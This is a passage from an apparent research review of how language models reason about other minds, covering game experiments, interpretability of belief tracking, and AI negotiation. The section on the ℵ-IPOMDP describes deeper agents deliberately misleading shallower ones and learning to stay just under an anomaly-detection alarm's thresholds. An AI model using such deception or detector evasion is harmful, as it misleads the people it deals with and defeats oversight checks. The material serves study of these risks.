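| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | 47% | Influence play |
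| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | 40% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | 23% | Influence play |

Gemini earned only 14.2 without the extra prompt, and none of the three accounts described its choices better than fixed probabilities did. Predicting first thus raised the payoff of every model that tried it. However, only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so accurate predictions can't explain why those two improved. The prompt more likely helped by getting the models to vary their choices. Without it, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked in at least 95% of rounds, and an employer who tracks choices soon learns to inspect someone who always shirks.

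The account that best fits a model's choices may still fit them poorly. When Sohail and colleagues simulated DeepSeek's choices using the fitted reinforcement learning account, the simulated player worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1%. For GPT-5, influence play reproduced the payoff and the amount of work, but predicted switches between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%.

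The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. As the program's level rose, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse, and GPT-5 did better. When DeepSeek predicted the program's move before choosing its own, its decline was less steep, but its overall score was no higher.

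Sohail and colleagues tested whether players adjusted their depth of reasoning by fitting a model that estimates, in each round, what level a player thinks the opponent is at. By this measure, GPT-5 mostly reasoned one level above each of the three programs, while people clearly did so only against the simplest. The researchers excluded the 45% of rounds in which the model found no dominant belief. Players who adapted correctly more often didn't score significantly higher than others in their group, so it is uncertain how much of GPT-5's advantage came from choosing the right depth.

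GPT-5 also had easier conditions. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, and it had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. A programmed opponent follows the same rule throughout, so a player can learn the pattern in its choices without attributing any reasoning to it, whereas a human opponent might notice that a strategy had stopped working and change it. The model data date from August to October 2025, so newer models may do better.

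### Models that seem to stay at one level

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reaches the less favourable conclusion that a language model recognises the type of game and plays at the level its training associates with that type. On this view, a larger model may start at a higher level, but it doesn't revise its choice as the game goes on.

Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. In earlier experiments with people, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

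When Teo told the largest model what the other players contributed on average, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, about the same as people do. It also contributed more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length. But it hardly ever contributed less in the final round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect, even if the prompt identified that round. In the two-thirds guessing game, the same model chose 44.44 at every temperature setting, whereas people's guesses cover several levels of reasoning.

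The flat contributions are weaker evidence than they seem, because each model was playing with copies of itself. If three copies keep contributing the same amount, a fourth that tracks them closely still has no reason to contribute less. The lack of a drop in the final round is stronger evidence, because a player can work out that it gains by keeping its tokens whatever the others do. However, Teo notes that more capable models in a benchmark by Affonso did stop cooperating in the last round, and he suggests that larger models may reason backwards from the end of a game. His finding, from a working draft about one family of small models from 2024, therefore conflicts less with GPT-5's results than it first seems to.

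### Reasoning from the rules or continuing a trend

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, used GPT-5, so the age of the model can't explain why they reached a different conclusion from Sohail and colleagues. In their game, 50 agents each decide whether to join a project after hearing what it costs that round. An agent who joins receives

private value + β × number who join − cost,

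and an agent who stays out receives nothing. The larger β is, the more each decision depends on what the others will do. In the game's equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current cost. An agent who works out the equilibrium from the rules doesn't need to know what happened in earlier rounds.

The researchers presented six costs either in a steady trend or in an order that jumped between high and low, and they varied how many past rounds the agents saw. If seeing past rounds helped only when the costs followed a trend, GPT-5 was probably continuing it. The table shows the typical gap between the number of agents who joined and the equilibrium number when β was 0.25.

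| Order of costs | No history | Three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Decreasing | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Jumping ("converging") | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumping ("diverging") | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of history largely disappears when there is no trend. This fits the converging order when β was 0.75, where history reduced the gap only from 18.7 to 14.2, but not the diverging order in the table, where history cut the gap by about four-fifths. Without history, each agent sees only the current cost, so the order shouldn't matter. Yet the gap in the first column ranged from 6.2 to 17.2, which suggests that the conditions differed in some other way.

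Using history can also be sensible in this game. The equilibrium is the best choice only if the others play it too, and without history they clearly didn't. An agent that sees 40 agents join when the equilibrium number was 30 learns something about how the others behave. The experiment can't distinguish such an agent from one that continues a trend without thinking about the others.

Liu and colleagues' interpretation is therefore consistent with GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors. A model that is good at finding patterns in recent rounds would do well against programs that follow fixed rules, but badly when the past gives little guidance.

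Findings on unfamiliar games conflict more sharply. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies in which models struggled. In one, by Nie and colleagues, models did much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games. In the other, by Georgousis and colleagues, models kept playing the usual strategy after a change in the payoffs had moved the equilibrium. Yet in Zhang and Sarkar's own test, the Ring 11–20 game, which was new to the models, three of the four chose the right action in at least 71% of trials when they knew the opponent's level. The prompts may explain the difference. Zhang and Sarkar told the models that a level-k player best-responds to level k − 1, which amounts to giving them the procedure. A model given only a table of payoffs has to work out that it should reason this way.

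### Negotiators who know what the other side wants

Using knowledge of another agent often takes more than choosing the right depth of reasoning. In a negotiation, each side can do better by trading something it cares little about for something it wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. A buyer and a seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date, and each had private priorities. In some conditions, the prompt gave one or both of them a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

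Each side's outcome below is on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal for that side. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's outcome | Seller's outcome | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer benefited rather than the seller. The seller's loss was less than two standard errors and may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the gain a shrewd seller would have made.

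In their written reasoning, models with the summary identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. They then moved their offers towards those priorities but got little in return. For example, sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior got prices within $1,000 of those who didn't. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

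Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by requiring each negotiator to write down something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. Each side could propose a reasonable trade, but the two proposals often didn't fit together.

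This result is compatible with the evidence that models can reason several levels deep. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, a model makes one choice with an exact payoff, whereas a negotiator has to compare packages of ten terms and plan over many turns. A model trained to be helpful might also give the buyer what the buyer wants because it has learned to accommodate people, even though it could have demanded something in return. Running the same negotiation with a model trained to bargain hard would help show whether the models lacked skill or motivation.

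### Choosing the same word without talking

In other situations, both sides want the same thing, but each must work out what the other will find obvious. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people make without communicating because each expects the other to make it. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, made the Schelling point depend on who knows what.

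Two language models each play a person with a particular job, and both have to pick the same word from a list of four. Suppose one plays a chef, the other plays a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "basil" and "house".

| Who knows the other's job | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | basil | It has to do with both jobs |
| Only the chef | spade | The gardener can't take the chef's job into account, and the chef knows this |
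| Neither | house | It doesn't depend on knowing either job |

The prompts told both players what each of them knew, and that the other player was aware of this too. Fourteen models played 1,260 games, and in some of them the prompt also asked the models to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice in the first two conditions. When just one player knew the other's job, most of the other models did so only 20% to 30% of the time. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word in one of every 16 games on average, so these models did better than chance, but not by much. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost always failed unless the prompt asked them to reflect, and even then they succeeded in only about 10% to 30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in this condition without that prompt.

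In the second condition, the typical mistake was that the player who knew both jobs chose "oven" or "basil", as if the other player knew both jobs too. Rocca and colleagues found many such errors in the models' written reasoning, where the models treated their private knowledge as shared. When asked to, weaker models often discussed what the other player knew, but they contradicted the prompt.

Some of the scoring is questionable. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, so the word associations may have suited it better than the other models. In the third condition, "house" isn't the only sensible choice. Two players who each chose the alphabetically first word would always match on "basil", but Rocca and colleagues would count that as accidental. The second condition is better evidence because the expected choice there follows more directly from what each player knows.

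A chef who chooses "oven" when the gardener doesn't know her job has lost track of her own position as well as the gardener's, because she hasn't recognized that only she knows her job. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test of Theory of Mind* (2026) focuses on this kind of self-knowledge and reports that models have particular trouble representing their own mental states. A model could therefore correctly predict where Ann will look for her notebook and still misjudge what it knows itself.

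A designer can also use actions to test whether a model keeps track of what it has seen. Suppose the model earns 10 points for opening the right one of two boxes and can give up 2 points to look inside first. If it saw someone fill one of the boxes, it should open that box immediately and earn 10. If it was away, guessing earns 5 on average and looking first earns 8, so it should look. A model that guesses in the second case, or looks inside in the first, isn't acting on an accurate record of what it has seen, even if it answers questions about other people well.

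## Finding belief representations inside a language model

Different computations can produce the same answers, and researchers can use a new story to tell them apart only if they think of one for which the computations give different answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation directly.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers, called activations, vary with the text, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

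### Reading a belief and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. Researchers run the model on many stories, record its activations at some token, and label each recording with what Ann believes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "drawer" if the total is above zero. If the probe is right about new stories, the activations contain enough information to work out Ann's belief.

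Being able to decode Ann's belief from the model's activations with a probe proves little by itself. The story determines what Ann believes, and the model has read the story, so its activations must contain that information in some form. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the belief, such as the fact that Ann left the room. And the model may never use the information.

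In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether its answer changes as they predicted. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) first read the beliefs of different characters from the activations and then altered those activations, which substantially changed the model's performance. This is evidence that the model uses these activations, but it doesn't show how the model computes the beliefs. To show that, researchers need to predict the particular wrong answer an intervention will produce.

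### The lookback mechanism

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. Under the rules in the prompt, characters know only what they did or saw, and the model should answer "unknown" about anything else. When asked what each character believes the cup contains, the model should therefore answer "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob. It got about 95% of such questions right.

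It seems to find the answer in much the same way as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to its owner. The number doesn't describe the coat, but matching the halves finds it. Prakash and colleagues call the half that stays with the information the address, the half that turns up later the pointer, and the information itself the payload. When the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, it goes through five steps:

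1. It labels everything by order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2. The bottle and the cup are objects 1 and 2, and the beer and the coffee are drinks 1 and 2.
2. It binds the labels together at the drinks. The activations at "coffee" now hold "character 2, object 2" as an address and "drink 2" as the payload.
3. It copies the labels of Carla and the cup from the question to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer.
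4. Attention heads match this pointer to the address at "coffee" and bring back "drink 2". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer itself. Attention heads match it to the same label at "coffee" and bring back the word. This is the answer lookback.

The matching uses the standard attention formula. The pointer produces a query vector q, each address produces a key vector k, and the weight on an earlier token is proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where d is the length of the vectors. If the exponent is 5 for "coffee" and 1 for "beer", then "coffee" gets 98% of their combined weight.

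Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce such a system because the model processes the story before it receives the question. With labels, the model can leave each piece of information where it is and retrieve it only if a question requires it.

### Swapping activations between stories

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. They again asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the same position in the original prompt, one layer at a time.

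If those activations hold the answer, the model should now say "tea". If they hold only a label, it should say "beer", because Carla's drink is drink 1 in the second story and drink 1 in the original story is beer. That answer is wrong for both stories. The model said "tea" when the researchers copied the activations after layer 56, but "beer" when they copied them at layers 34 to 52, a result that memorising answers to stories like these would not explain.

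Other swaps tested the earlier steps. In every row of the table, the original answer is "coffee" and the other story introduces Carla first.

| Activations copied from the other story | Drinks in the other story | Layers | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Tea and water | 34–52 | Beer |
| Last token | Tea and water | After 56 | Tea |
| Both drinks, "beer" to "beer" and "coffee" to "coffee" | Coffee and beer | 33–38 | Beer |
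| Names and containers, with the activations at the drinks held fixed | Tea and water | 20–34 | Beer |

Copying "beer" onto "beer" has an effect, so the activations must hold labels as well as the word. In the last row, the drinks have to be held fixed. Otherwise, both copies of the label change together and still match, and the answer does not switch to "beer".

Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had already answered correctly, so the results explain how the model succeeds but not why it sometimes fails.

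### When one character can see the other

If the story also includes the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates another label for this sentence and places one copy at the sentence and another at the question. Matching the two copies brings information about Carla into the question about Bob.

They tested this on a story in which Bob can't see Carla and the model answers "unknown". They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a story in which he can see her. Replacing the activations at the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer to the drink at layers 10 to 23, while replacing those at the question did so only after layer 31. Between these layers, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced. This is consistent with the two sets having to match, since replacing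 only one would leave them mismatched.

It is less certain what this lookback retrieves. Early evidence suggests that it retrieves Carla's label, but in a story with two characters, "the person Bob can see" and "the person who isn't Bob" are the same person. A story with three characters could distinguish between these descriptions.

The characters in these stories never hold false beliefs, because each container is filled only once and a character is either right about its contents or doesn't know them. When neither character can see the other, the same steps would also answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't a question about belief. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which includes false beliefs. They also analysed two other open models.

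### A few parameters that affect many abilities

Another approach is to damage a model and see what it can no longer do. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, a preprint of a study that *npj Artificial Intelligence* published that August, looked for the parameters that matter most to performance on theory-of-mind stories. They scored each parameter by

sensitivity = average of g²,

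where g is how fast the model's error on a story changes as that parameter changes. They took the highest-scoring parameters, excluded those that also matter for predicting ordinary web text, and set the rest to the average value of the other parameters in the same matrix. As little as 0.001% of the parameters was enough to lower scores, which in a model with 8 billion would be 80,000. Changing the same number at random had virtually no effect.

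The table shows accuracy before and after the change for five of the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Mislabelled container, closed | Mislabelled container, open | Average of eight story types | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% → 32% | 42% → 50% | 62% → 49% | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88% → 96% | 41% → 17% | 61% → 52% | 8.3 → 8.3 |
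| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 25% | 80% → 53% | 67% → 43% | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 19% → 55% | 58% → 46% | 38% → 38% | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74% → 73% | 51% → 41% | 62% → 63% | 7.8 → 7.7 |

After the damage, Llama 3 8B Instruct got better at stories in which a label misleads the character and much worse at those in which she can see inside the container. It may have become more likely to assume that characters are mistaken, which doesn't look like losing the ability to represent false beliefs. The average drops are also somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score most.

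Most of the damaged models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and at MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary positional encoding, which most of these models use to represent word order. It rotates parts of the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position. If one part turns 10° per token, a query at position 30 has turned 300° and a key at position 20 has turned 200°, and only the 100° difference affects how well they match. Different parts turn at different speeds, and the sensitive parameters were concentrated in the parts with the strongest activations.

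Changing them also disturbed the "attention sink", the first token of a text, which absorbs attention that a head doesn't use elsewhere. In the opening lines of *The Waste Land*, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas. Lookbacks depend on attention reaching the right earlier word, so this damage might well break them, although neither study tested that.

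"Theory-of-mind parameters" is a misleading description. Removing a fuse may silence a radio, but the fuse isn't specifically for music. The harmless random changes show only that the selected parameters matter more than most, though Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, takes them as a sign that these parameters have a specialised function. A stronger control would use the same method to select parameters for a task that doesn't involve minds, such as tracking where objects are, and compare the damage.

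Jamba doesn't use rotary encoding, and no set of its parameters lowered its average score when changed. That fits the explanation, but Jamba also differs from the other models in much of its architecture, and it was the only model of its kind in the study.

### Whether the machinery is specific to minds

*On Emergent Social World Models* examines whether models use the same components for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. General ability could explain much of this correlation, though theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did.

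The researchers then intervened on 20 of the models, adapting a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions involved in theory of mind. The method compares activity during stories that require theory of mind with activity during similar stories that don't. For example, a story in which Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out could be compared with one in which a printed bus schedule goes out of date. The researchers set to zero the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of each model's units.

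Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory of mind by 0.25 and on pragmatics by 0.30 on a log-odds scale. Zeroing the same number of the least responsive units also lowered accuracy, and the extra drop from the selected units was only 0.06 and 0.07. A model that starts at 70% on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5% with the selected units zeroed, compared with 66% with the least responsive units zeroed. This is modest evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share components in the model.

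Scores on the general language tests did not clearly decline, but the drop in pragmatics was not clearly larger than the drop on those tests. Zeroing the selected units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, about as much as it hurt the other two. The shared components could therefore be for keeping track of things, which both kinds of test require.

In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) tested this possibility more directly by applying the logic of Zaitchik's photograph test to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompts independently varied what a character believed, what was actually true, and which answer was correct. Sahin found attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation still matches the world. These heads affected the answer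 whether the representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting when a representation is out of date, rather than memorising the stories or using machinery reserved for minds. This is a student's study of a single model, so it needs repeating, but other early work points the same way. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, a working draft by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), reports that one mechanism separates belief from reality, fiction from fact, and the past from the present.

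A general mechanism can still be part of a theory of mind, since people also use memory and attention to follow what others believe. But if the model compares an old state of the world with a new one, it should have more trouble with beliefs that never matched the world, such as Esther's expectation of truffles in Nickel and colleagues' story. Their models did badly on stories like that one, although nobody has shown that this is the reason.

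### From answering to acting

The swapped drinks are good evidence against pure memorisation, at least in the models and stories that Prakash and colleagues studied. But a model might still compute the answer to a simple story and rely on a familiar pattern for a harder one. Researchers could test this by repeating the swaps on stories the model gets wrong and finding the first step that fails.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts and open models with no more than 70 billion parameters. One exception, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, reports that attention heads in models that also process images can distinguish what is known from different perspectives. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on the leading closed models. Models that reason at length are also harder to study because they can write "Bob doesn't know what is in the cup" and later take the answer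 from that text. An intervention at the last token would then miss the earlier step where the model worked out what Bob knows.

These experiments also examine only how models answer questions. A model might use one mechanism to say what Bob believes and another to decide what to do. Researchers could test this by having the model play a waiter who earns a point for telling Bob something he doesn't know and loses one for telling him something he does. If Bob can't see Carla, the waiter should tell him about the coffee. The researchers would then copy in the activations from a story in which Bob can see her. If the waiter keeps quiet, the representation that changes the model's answers also guides its actions. If the waiter still tells Bob about the coffee, while the model answers that Bob already knows, the model's answers and actions rely on different mechanisms.

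## What happens when one agent models the other better

Two agents that reason about each other rarely do it equally well. The agent that reasons more deeply can predict what the other will infer from its actions, and choose actions that lead to the inference it wants. The other agent can't discover this by updating its beliefs, because none of its hypotheses describes such an opponent.

### The hypothesis Ann lacks

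Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero. An agent in an interactive POMDP considers only models below its own level, so it assigns zero probability to any opponent at its own level or above. Adding a level lets it model opponents one level higher, but it still can't model those at its new level or above. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) trace this limit to self-reference, since an agent that modelled a deeper opponent would have to model itself from the outside.

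An earlier version of that work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), includes a game that shows how a deeper player can use it. In the slightly simplified version here, only Ben knows which of two equally likely payoff tables applies. In each of 12 rounds, Ben picks a row while Ann picks a column. They see each other's choices but learn the payoffs only at the end. The numbers are what Ann pays Ben.

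| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Ann assumes that Ben doesn't model her and expects her to pick at random. He would then prefer Top in table 1, where Top averages 2 and Bottom 0.67, and he would prefer Bottom in table 2. Ann allows a 10% chance that he makes a mistake. In the first round she picks Right, where she loses 1.6 on average, compared with 2 for Left or Middle.

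Suppose table 1 applies and Ben is as simple as Ann thinks. He picks Top and gains 2. Ann is now 90% sure that table 1 applies, so she picks Middle from then on and loses nothing more.

If Ben models Ann, he picks Bottom instead. He loses 2 in the first round, but his choice makes Ann 90% sure of table 2, so she switches to Left. He keeps picking Bottom and wins 4 from her in each of the 11 remaining rounds. After the second round, she is 99% sure of the wrong table. Over 12 rounds he gains 11 × 4 − 2 = 42, compared with 2 for the simple Ben.

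Ann would still pick Left if she gave a 10% probability to the hypothesis that Ben is misleading her. Seeing his choices wouldn't change that probability, because a misleading Ben in table 1 picks Bottom exactly as often as a simple Ben in table 2.

### What another level is worth

If Ann expects to be misled, she reads Bottom as a sign of table 1 and picks Right, which earns her 2 a round. Alon and colleagues also simulated this case, and their misleading row player attributed the column player's odd choices to random error and kept losing. But if Ben is simple and picks Top, Ann loses 2 every round by always suspecting him. The extra level of reasoning helps her only if Ben is at the level she assumes.

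The gains also shrink at higher orders of theory of mind. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij simulated four competitive games in 2013. Agents with first- and second-order theory of mind clearly beat less capable opponents, but third-order theory of mind added much less. In a 2022 study of negotiation, they found higher orders especially useful in unpredictable situations.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, looked for the same pattern in tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide forces between battlefields. Each player spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. The player with more trips to a state won it, and the player with more states won the match. The researchers estimated each player's level from their plan. A level-0 plan puts about 11 trips in every state, and each higher level gives up one more state to strengthen the rest, so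 a level-4 plan has five strong states. The table shows how many more matches people's plans won than level-0 plans, after adjusting for age, education and similar factors.

| Level of the plan | People only | A few language models added | Equal numbers of people's and models' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −2 to 4 | −3 to 9 | −2 to 8 |
| 4 | 34 | 41 | 44 |
| 5 or more | 23 | 14 | −1 |

Only the level-4 advantage was clear in all three tournaments. The advantage at level 5 and above was weak in the first and not statistically significant in the other two. That may reflect the rules of the game more than any general limit on useful reasoning. Winning takes five of the nine states, so a player who is strong in four must also take one they have mostly given up. The levels are also a rough guess at how people thought. A plan with 60 trips to one state and 5 to each of the others counts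 as level 0, although it is far from an even split.

People took all of the top ten places in both mixed tournaments, and Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people outperform language models. This is true of the average model, but the best models of late 2025 did better than the average person. The published scores imply that the average person won about 238 of 413 matches in the third tournament, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 wins, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268.

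### Noticing that no model fits

A shallow agent can still notice when its predictions fail. The ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP) extends an interactive POMDP with an alarm for such failures and a policy to follow when the alarm goes off.

Alon and colleagues tested this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender either makes offers at random or wants to keep at least a certain amount. Refusing low offers leads to better ones from the second kind of sender but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept everything a random sender offers.

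A deeper sender therefore pretends to be random by opening with a fairly high offer and then making low ones. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence, and a receiver using Bayes' rule has no reason to reconsider. In the simulations, the deeper sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The alarm makes two checks on each model of the sender:

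1. Do the offers look typical of that model? A random sender should make each offer about once in 12 rounds, so the same low offer nine times is suspicious. When a model's offers depend on earlier rounds, the program compresses the sequence with gzip, a standard file compressor, and compares the result with simulated sequences. Repetitive offers compress too well.
2. Is the receiver's total reward plausible? A receiver who accepts everything from a random sender should earn about 6 in 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A total of 2.4 is more than three standard deviations too low.

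If a model fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every model, it refuses all later offers, although this costs it money too. The threat of refusal works because the deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusals and has a reason to avoid them.

With the alarm, senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and make some good ones. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In the game with two tables, Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to a Ben who tries to mislead Ann, and matched him with an Ann who reasons more deeply than he does. When her choices fitted none of his models, he switched to the row with the better worst case, which is Top in table 1. This is also the honest choice. Ann's best reply to it is Middle, so neither gained anything from then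 on.

The alarm can also hurt the receiver, and no setting was best against every sender. Strict settings often flagged senders who really were random, and the receiver then refused offers it should have taken. These refusals gained it nothing, because a random sender doesn't respond to them. Most settings led to no deal with a sender who wanted to keep at least half. With a less demanding sender, some settings cut the receiver's reward to less than half of what it earned without the alarm.

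A deeper agent can also learn to stay just inside the alarm's limits. In the simulations, senders worked out how far they could go without triggering the alarm, and triggered it only when staying inside the limits no longer benefited them. Alon and colleagues accept that the alarm limits deception but doesn't end it. The alarm also can't distinguish deception from a bad model, since the receiver may be wrong about how ordinary senders behave. In its basic form, the alarm goes off even if the receiver earns *more* than it expected.

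### Stronger and weaker negotiators

People are starting to let AI agents bargain for them, and one side's agent may be much better at it than the other's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real products such as phones, cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget.

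OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while GPT-3.5 did worst overall. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with more parameters got better prices in both roles. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, discounts differed by 14.9 percentage points between the best and worst sellers, compared with 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

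A field trial found similar differences with people's own belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

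For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 of them ranked the Opus results higher, not many more than the 14 expected by chance. The participants were volunteers from one company in a friendly market, and larger losses might be easier to notice.

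Neither study shows that the stronger models won by understanding the other side better. They may also have been better at arithmetic, following instructions or not giving up too early. Some of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study spent more than their budget, paid more than the retail price or sold below cost, and an agent can make any of these mistakes without misjudging the other side. Cosentino and colleagues' car sellers knew what the buyer wanted and gained nothing from it, so better information about the other side isn't always enough to get a better deal.

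To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the negotiating model the same and change only its predictions of the other side. If a Haiku agent did as well as an Opus agent once it received Opus's predictions, modelling would explain the gap. The earlier experiments with simulated opponents came closest to this test. In those, a separate simulation helped buyers but hardly helped sellers.

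### What people and models expect of each other

In guessing games like Nagel's, Barak and Costa-Gomes's participants picked lower numbers against language models than against people. They were right to do so, because in work by Alekseenko and colleagues, cited by Teo, models played closer to the equilibrium than people had.

Most models make a similar distinction. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the two-thirds version and told them they were playing against people, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Each model played 50 times under each description. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, made no consistent distinction. For the other 21, the median guess was 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI.

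Kim interprets this as self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above people. There is strong evidence that they expect less reasoning from people, since all 21 guessed lower against AIs than against people. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker, because the average difference was only about one point. A model could also have learned from text that language models play close to the equilibrium, and guessed accordingly without any view of itself. A guess of 20 against people may also be accurate, since the best guess in the first round of Nagel's experiment would have been 24.5.

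Each side can also misjudge what the other expects. Suppose nine models assume human opponents and guess 20, while one person expects perfect play from machines and guesses 0. The average is 18 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 12, so the models win. The person was right that the models can reason further than most people, but didn't anticipate that they would assume their opponents were human.

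People don't always adjust to machines. In the Blotto tournaments, most people hardly changed their plans when language models joined. They may have had no clear idea of how a model would divide its resources, whereas in the guessing game it is obvious which way to adjust.

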